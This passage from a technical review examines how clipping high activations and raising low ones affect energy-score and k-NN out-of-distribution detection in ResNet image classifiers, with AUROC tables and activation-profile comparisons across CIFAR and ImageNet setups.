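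For the energy score, Guglielmo and Masana tested lowering high activations and raising low ones separately. Together, these two changes make up the full shift, so this is a complete two-by-two experiment of the kind missing for k-NN. The table gives the change in average AUROC, in percentage points, compared with the unmodified energy score.

| ID data | Network | Lowering only | Raising only | Both |
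|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | +1.53 | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | +1.16 | +0.88 | +1.53 |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | +1.01 | +1.86 | +2.45 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | +2.01 | +2.17 | +2.86 |

Both changes help on average on every network, but the gain from each depends on whether the other has already been made. On ImageNet, lowering high activations improves results by 2.01 points by itself but by only 0.69 after the low ones have been raised. On CIFAR-10, raising low activations helps slightly by itself but makes results 1.33 points worse after the high ones have been lowered. Calculating each change's share of the improvement from a single order would therefore be misleading, and there is no reason to expect the effects of normalization and clipping to depend less on order.

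Lowering high activations was also more reliable than raising low ones, which the averages don't show. Lowering high activations improved AUROC on all 22 combinations of ID and OOD data. Raising low ones reduced it on five of them, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, where AUROC fell by 1.52 points. On SSB-hard with ImageNet as the ID data, lowering high activations improved AUROC by 0.64 points, raising low ones reduced it by 0.38, and doing both reduced it by 0.80.

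This is fairly good evidence that limiting high activations helps the energy score. It doesn't show that high activations are the main problem, since raising low ones helped more on both versions of ImageNet.

### Do unfamiliar images have higher peaks?

Sun, Guo and Li attribute ReAct's success to unusually high activations in OOD images. To see how general this pattern is, Guglielmo and Masana averaged the sorted activations of each OOD dataset and compared each average with the ID profile.

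In the ImageNet ResNet-50, the strongest activations of OOD images are higher than those of ID images for every OOD set, which fits the explanation. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the pattern is reversed. OOD images have higher low-ranked activations than ID images and a flatter profile overall, with no peaks for clipping to remove.

The ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 resemble the one for CIFAR-10, so Guglielmo and Masana suggest that the pattern depends more on the network than on the dataset. ImageNet-200 is the most informative case because its images come from ImageNet, yet its profile differs from that of the ImageNet ResNet-50. However, the two networks were trained on different numbers of classes, which could also explain the difference.

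A second measurement, which doesn't depend on vector length, gives a similar result. Guglielmo and Masana calculated the share of an image's total activation that comes from units above a given percentile. Doubling every activation leaves this share unchanged, so it depends only on the vector's direction. In three of the four test setups, the share was larger for ID images than for OOD images at most percentiles. In those setups, clipping each vector at a fixed fraction of its length would therefore tend to change the direction of ID vectors more than that of OOD vectors. This could help k-NN if the largest activations differ between ID images of the same class, or hurt it if they are what those images have in common.

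Lowering high activations improves OOD detection even when OOD images have lower peak activations than ID images. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average energy score by 0.63 for ID images but only 0.09 for OOD images, so the gap between the two averages shrank from 3.13 to 2.60. As on ImageNet, a reduction in spread more than made up for the smaller gap. The standard deviation fell by 30% for ID scores and 16% for OOD scores, so the useful change here was mostly to the ID images.

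The claim that removing outliers improves detection therefore has two versions that need to be assessed separately. Results on all four networks fit the broader version, that extreme activations add variation to the scores of all images. The narrower version, that OOD images have abnormal peaks and clipping exposes them, fits the ImageNet ResNet-50 but not the three ResNet-18 networks. Neither version has been tested this way on the SupCon network where clipping greatly improved k-NN detection.

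*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives changes to the features from a loss function and finds that the best change depends on the OOD data. Clipping large values corresponds to a stronger "information bottleneck" term, which penalizes features for retaining unnecessary information about the input. Noisier OOD datasets need this stronger penalty. If this also holds for distance-based detection, the share of the improvement due to clipping would vary with the test images, even for a single network.
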